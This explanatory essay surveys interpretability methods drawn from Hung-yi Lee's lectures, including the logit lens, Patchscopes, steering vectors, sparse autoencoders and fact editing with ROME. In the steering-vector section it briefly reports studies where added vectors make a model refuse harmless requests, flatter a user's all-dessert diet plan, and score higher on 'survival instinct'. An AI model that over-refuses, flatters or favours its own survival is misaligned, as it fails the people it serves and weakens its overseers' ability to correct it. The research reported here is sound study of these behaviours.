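A hint is visible in the prompt, so a model could mention it without any access to its own workings. More recent experiments use concept injection, in which researchers add a vector for some concept directly to the model's internal representations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes answer accurately, in a setting unlike their training or normal use.

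Injecting "bread" might just make the model more likely to write "bread". *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses this by injecting the concept only while the model processes the first turn of a conversation, then removing it before the question. The text is identical with and without the injection, so it contains no clue. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper claims only that traces of the concept remained and affected later processing, not that the model has a special ability to monitor itself.

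*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition with four conditions. A report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation *of* the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The study presents evidence for this last condition too, which *Latent Introspection* leaves to future work.

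The clearest negative result comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), in which researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name it without error. Yet no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A model may therefore contain a state that affects its behaviour even when it reports nothing unusual.

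### The logit lens

On a March 2025 slide, Lee asks from which layer a network knows that a sentence is positive. Given these results, it would be unwise to accept the model's own typed answer. In both the March and September lectures, Lee turns to the logit lens, which gets words out of a model differently, by applying its final word-prediction step to its earlier layers.

It is possible because of the residual stream, in which every intermediate vector has the same length as the final one and fits the same last step. The example in Lee's September slides is a prompt that ends with the French word "fleur" ("flower") and an opening quotation mark for its Chinese translation:

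1. Run the prompt through the model and save the last token's vector after every layer.
2. Multiply each saved vector by the LM head, the matrix that normally gives scores only after the last layer.
3. Apply softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.
4. Write down the most likely token at each layer.

The prediction at layer *j* is *p*ⱼ = softmax(*U* · *h*ⱼ), where *h*ⱼ is the vector at that layer and *U* is the LM head. Real models also rescale the vector before multiplying it by *U*. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction, 花 ("flower").

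Lee credits two sources from 2020. In January, he and his students published *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu et al., 2020). BERT learns to fill in missing words, so its output layer gives a word for each position in the sentence rather than predicting the next word. They fed the output layer vectors from earlier layers, which it had never received in training, and got most of the input sentence back. For most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers recovered over 80% of the tokens. Later that year, a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described the logit lens in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post applied the idea to GPT-2, which predicts the next word, so reading the layers in order showed how that prediction developed.

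The "fleur" example comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They gave Meta's Llama 2 four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth for it to translate. In the middle layers, the logit lens produced the English word "flower", although there was no English in the prompt. The largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases:

| Layers | Spread of the predictions | Leading language |
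|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost even across the vocabulary | None |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues think that when Llama 2 translates French into Chinese, its middle layers represent concepts rather than an intermediate English translation. In their interpretation, the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because nearly 90% of the training text was English. They support this by showing that the middle-layer vectors lie largely in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. Those directions may hold the context or the target language, but the logit lens doesn't detect them. Because the lens converts every vector into a vocabulary item, it will return an English word even if the vector doesn't represent a word in any language.

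### Is a model's thinking "transparent"?

Lee's March slides introduce the logit lens under the heading "Actually, a language model's thinking is transparent", which is too strong a claim. In 2024 he had used almost the same words for a decision tree that a reader can follow, and had called language models "Not interpretable".

The lens leaves out everything that the later layers would have added. Training doesn't require the early layers to produce vectors that make sense without those additions, and the vectors often don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On one passage, it gave nothing intelligible for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often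 just the input token. It also systematically favoured some words, so a change in its output from one layer to the next may not reflect a change in the model's prediction.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A* · *h* + *b*)

In the tuned lens, the matrix *A* and vector *b* translate a layer's vectors into the form the last layer uses. Training adjusts *A* and *b*, but not the model, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The resulting predictions were more accurate and much less biased than the logit lens's. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens. Removing these from the model's vectors showed that they tended to matter to its output as well.

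The tuned lens, however, learns to predict the model's final output, so it would learn to turn a middle-layer "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. Although neither lens gives a transcript of the model's thinking, the logit lens shows what a layer looks like in the vocabulary of the last layer, while the tuned lens shows how well one could already predict the answer from that layer.

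Students can try this in *GenAI-ML HW3* (2025), a homework by the teaching assistants 蔡, 上官 and 標. Its ten multiple-choice questions are on the logit lens, Patchscopes and function vectors (directions linked to particular behaviours). The sample code runs on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and covers the logit lens but not Patchscopes. The assistants tell students that the logit lens helps them understand a model's "reasoning process", and list the tuned lens paper as further reading. I would want students to read that paper before they interpret the early layers.

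### Patchscopes

Lee points out two more limits of the logit lens. It gives only one token, and that token is a prediction of what comes next. For 李宏毅老師 ("Teacher Hung-yi Lee"), the lens might return 是 ("is"), a sensible next word that gives no information about who he is.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get round this with patching, which means copying a representation from one run of a model into another. In Lee's example:

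1. Run the model on 李宏毅老師 and save the last token's vector at some layer.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Please briefly introduce [X]".
3. Run the second prompt, but replace the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue and read what it writes.

On Lee's slide, the answer is "a teacher at National Taiwan University". If the second prompt asks for X's secrets instead, the answer is that he is a chubby geek. (The joke is at his own expense, and these seem to be illustrations more than experimental results.)

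The best demonstration in the paper is with "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researchers took the vector at the last word, "Wales", from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, and had the model describe it:

| Layer | What the description refers to |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
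| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and charitable work |

The vector seems to represent Wales the country at first, then take in more of the preceding words at each layer. The logit lens would probably miss this, since it does badly on early layers. This is also a reason not to assume that little happens in the first 40 layers of Llama 2, where the logit lens showed no clear prediction.

Even so, Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information to the description that wasn't in the vector. The vector at layer 6 may hold Diana's dates, or it may only identify her, with later layers supplying the rest. The placeholder can also interfere. If the patch goes in at a later layer, the earlier layers still contain the original "x", which the model can draw on while writing. The researchers suggest this may be why descriptions became less accurate after about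 layer 5.

They also compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 kinds of fact, such as a company's CEO or a country's currency. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and worse on one. For CEOs, it scored 47.8% against the probe's 5.0%. But the scoring favored Patchscopes, which was counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of layer to patch into, while the probe had to rank the right answer first. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples each.

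Lee himself raises another doubt in the March version, asking on the slide whether the examples in the second prompt influence the answer. That prompt is the list "Leonardo: American actor, TSMC: Taiwanese company, X". Without a patch, the model continues with "American social media platform", because X is also the name of a website. With the patch, it continues with "professor at National Taiwan University". The examples almost certainly influence the answer's form, since they and the answer all give a place and a category. They could also influence its content, because a list that mentions Taiwan makes another Taiwanese entry more likely.

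The unpatched run is a useful control because it shows what the prompt produces alone. A better control would be to patch in the name of someone with a different job in a different place, such as a plumber from Ohio. If the model still outputs "professor at National Taiwan University", the answer is coming from the prompt.

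## Evidence from changing the model: neurons, steering vectors and edited facts

The March 2025 lecture begins with single neurons. Suppose one neuron is active whenever a model swears. Lee points out on his slides that this is only a correlation, as with a probe, so he adds a second condition, that the model can't swear without the neuron. He also lists an optional third condition, that stronger activation goes with stronger swear words.

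Removing a neuron usually means setting its output to zero, but Lee puts a question mark after the zero. His doubt is reasonable because if a neuron's output is normally around 5, zero may be unusual enough to break the model.

### Why single neurons often fail the test

One of Lee's examples comes from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, in which Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched BERT for neurons that help it choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". One neuron stood out for singular words and another for plural ones. The search found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun.

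When the researchers set the plural neuron to zero, plural words became less likely, including some, such as "both" and "several", that they hadn't used to find the neuron. But BERT still nearly always chose the right form. In four sets of test sentences, editing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of its choices. The word "scattered" also became less likely, although it isn't grammatically plural (as in "scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together more than it tracks a rule of grammar.

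Lee gives two reasons why single neurons are hard to interpret. Several neurons can share a job, so the rest can still do it when one is removed, and one neuron can have several jobs. In his example, neurons 123, 643 and 3987 together make the model write Chinese, and neuron 123 also belongs to another trio with a different job. A layer of 4,096 neurons could do only 4,096 jobs if each job had its own neuron, but combinations of neurons would allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ jobs even if each neuron could only be on or off.

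### Steering vectors

If a job belongs to a combination of neurons, it makes sense to look for it in the whole layer's output. Lee treats a representation as a trait plus everything else. He averages the representations from prompts where the model shows the trait, then subtracts the average from prompts where it doesn't. With two numbers per representation instead of 4,096, this might give:

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

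The second number is the same in both groups and cancels out, so the steering vector is (2, 0). To test it, a researcher adds it to a representation from an unrelated prompt, turning (1, 4) into (3, 4) for example, and sees whether the trait appears. The method depends on everything else averaging out. If the prompts in the first group were all about food, the vector would also encode food.

Lee's main example is refusal, where adding the vector makes a model turn down a harmless request. He also covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, drawing on *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). They reduced the "everything else" problem by using pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. In one demonstration, a user proposed eating only dessert at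 every meal. Llama 2 called this a great idea when the vector was added, but explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat when it was subtracted.

The multiple-choice results were less impressive for sycophancy than for other traits. These are the average probabilities that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing each trait, on 50 new questions:

| Trait | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
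|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the last figure, but it didn't. The vector did shift free-form answers, as rated by GPT-4, in the expected direction, so the effect of a steering vector can depend on how one measures it. Panickssery and colleagues also found that stronger steering made the text worse. The method is still a standard baseline, used for example in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

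A vector can also set off a whole task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They then looked for the attention heads that passed on what the task was:

1. Record each head's average output on prompts with correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the task is no longer clear.
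3. Run the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its recorded average.
4. Measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that helped most (ten in GPT-J). The researchers added it to prompts that contained a word but no examples. They tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. Adding the average of a whole layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right heads.

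These heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that information collects at the labels. The vector had little effect when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The vector may therefore identify the task "find the opposite" without containing any opposites. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) has since applied the technique to negated sentences.

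### Sparse autoencoders

With steering vectors, researchers have to decide in advance which trait to look for. Lee asks whether they could find all of a layer's vectors at once, and writes each representation *h* as a sum:

*h* = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α_K *v*_K + *e*

The feature vectors *v* are the same for every input, while the weights α and the error *e* change. Making the errors small is not enough. As Lee shows, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce any list of three numbers perfectly and explain nothing. He therefore adds a penalty for using many vectors at once, and minimises

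L = Σ ‖*e*‖² + λ Σ α,

where the sums cover all the representations and all their weights, none of which is negative. A larger λ leaves fewer vectors in use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to do this. Its first layer computes the weights, and its second layer rebuilds the representation from the feature vectors.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The features explained at least 65% of the variance in the representations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

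Lee's slides include feature 1013764, which responds to errors in code. According to a new edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), it was active when a programmer had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same typo appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. The researchers then set the feature to chosen values:

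| Code in the prompt | Feature set to | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | An error message |
| Contains the typo | −5 times its maximum | The result the code would give without the typo |

After a small change to the second prompt, the model rewrote the code without the typo. This feature does much better on Lee's test than the plural neuron did. However, setting the feature to a negative value is far more drastic than removing it, because its value is never below zero in normal use. The result shows that the feature can influence how the model treats errors, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

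### How useful the features are

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of getting two Gemma models to bring a given concept into their answers. Another language model scored each answer for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of them gave a total of zero. They also tested how well each method detected concepts in text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
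|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Lee's subtraction method was the best detector but a poor way to steer the model. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues tested was also poor for steering.

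Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels caused some of the autoencoders' poor results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept only the best matches. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as one of the fine-tuning methods, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of "controlled" damage and see its main use in research.

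A more basic doubt is whether the features are the model's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports a synthetic test with known features, in which three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features despite explaining about 71% of the variance. On real models, autoencoders with partly random components scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that involved changing the model. High average scores are therefore poor evidence for any particular feature. The code-error feature has better support because researchers tested it individually.

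### Editing a single fact

A steering vector works only while someone is adding it. The May 2025 lecture is mostly about lasting changes to a model's parameters, which Lee calls "minimally invasive surgery". In the slides, National Taiwan University's *Model Editing* (2025), his sample fact is that the most handsome man in the world is Hung-yi Lee. Ordinary fine-tuning on this one example might teach the model to give the same answer when someone asks who is president of the United States. Lee judges an edit by three criteria:

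- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question that the editor set out to change.
- **Generalization:** it also gives the new answer when the question takes a different form.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

Researchers disagree about how much generalization to expect from an edited fact. The easiest test is to paraphrase the question. A harder one reverses the question and asks who Hung-yi Lee is. Portability requires the model to combine the new fact with others, for instance to say where the most handsome man in the world works. A student's notes on the lecture, *[2025李宏毅ML] 第10講:人工智慧的微創手術* (2025), describe portability as the most difficult.

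The simplest method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the parameters. The model may not answer in line with the fact, so the prompt also includes examples of when to use it and when to ignore it.

MEND trains a second network to turn the update that fine-tuning would make into a more precise one. Converting the update for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix directly would take about a trillion parameters, so MEND works with two much smaller vectors whose product is the update.

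### Moving the Space Needle to Taipei

Lee spends more time on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed partly to find out where models store facts. They moved Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, and Lee moves it to Taipei. The first stage locates the fact:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model and save every representation. The model predicts "Seattle".
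2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved representation, at one token and one layer.
4. See how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, then try the next representation.

Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence.

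The second stage changes one matrix, *W*, in one of those feed-forward layers. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table in which a key *k*, representing the subject, produces a value *Wk*. (These keys are not the ones used in attention.) The editor takes the Space Needle's key, *k*\*, and uses gradient descent to find a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Taipei". The new matrix is then

*W*new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

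The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. As a small example, let *C* be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let *W* = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], *k*\* = (1, 0) and *v*\* = (0, 3). The old value is *Wk*\* = (2, 0), so the correction is (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives [[−2, 0], [3, 0]], and adding the result to *W* gives [[0, 1], [3, 1]].

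| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2.5) |

The key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.5, 1) overlaps with the Space Needle's key by half, so its value gets half the correction. If another Seattle landmark had a key like that, the edit might also shift the model's answer about that landmark's location toward Taipei.

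Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization (paraphrases) | Locality (similar subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

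ROME was the only method that did well on all three. But the scoring was generous, since an edit passed if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have output something else. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because it changed only one layer and used a single statement. Fine-tuning for longer, with examples of what should stay the same, would be a stronger comparison.

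### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME's success in changing a fact at a particular layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared how strongly the noise-and-restore method pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the noise-and-restore results raised this only to 94.8%.

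Edits worked over 96% of the time, by the measure used, in every layer tested except the last. An edit can apparently override a fact as it passes through the model, wherever the fact came from. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that changing a layer can change the answer, but weak evidence that the layer held the original fact.

An edit may also change less than it seems to. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change a model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

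Later work suggests this is a general problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual tests leave out negative examples. A model that has learned to write "Taipei" whenever the prompt contains "Space Needle" would pass most of them, but it might also write that the Space Needle is *not* in Taipei. Using tests based on negation and fact-checking, the paper found that even leading methods often relied on such shortcuts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), which studies superficial edits in newer models, still counts an edit as effective if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one.

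*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that editing success rates fell substantially when models had to answer questions under realistic conditions. The rates collapsed when the researchers made many edits one after another, which keeping a model up to date would require. ROME's developers intended it for one fact at a time, and they later built MEMIT to insert many facts together.

Lee's students can see some of these problems in National Taiwan University's *ML2025 Homework 8 Model Editing* (2025), where they replace a fine-tuning routine with ROME and edit a fact in GPT-2 XL. The sample edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Students test their own edit with five prompts, including one that reverses the fact and one that tests portability. They then compare ROME on 10 facts, ROME on 80 and MEMIT on 80. The marking is stricter than in the ROME paper because the model has to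 produce the target words immediately.

The next year's version, National Taiwan University's *ML 2026 Spring HW6 Model Editing* (2026), has almost the same experiments and still uses GPT-2 XL. It adds a paper on WISE, a newer method, to the reading list. WISE is one of the methods whose scores dropped in *The Mirage of Model Editing*.
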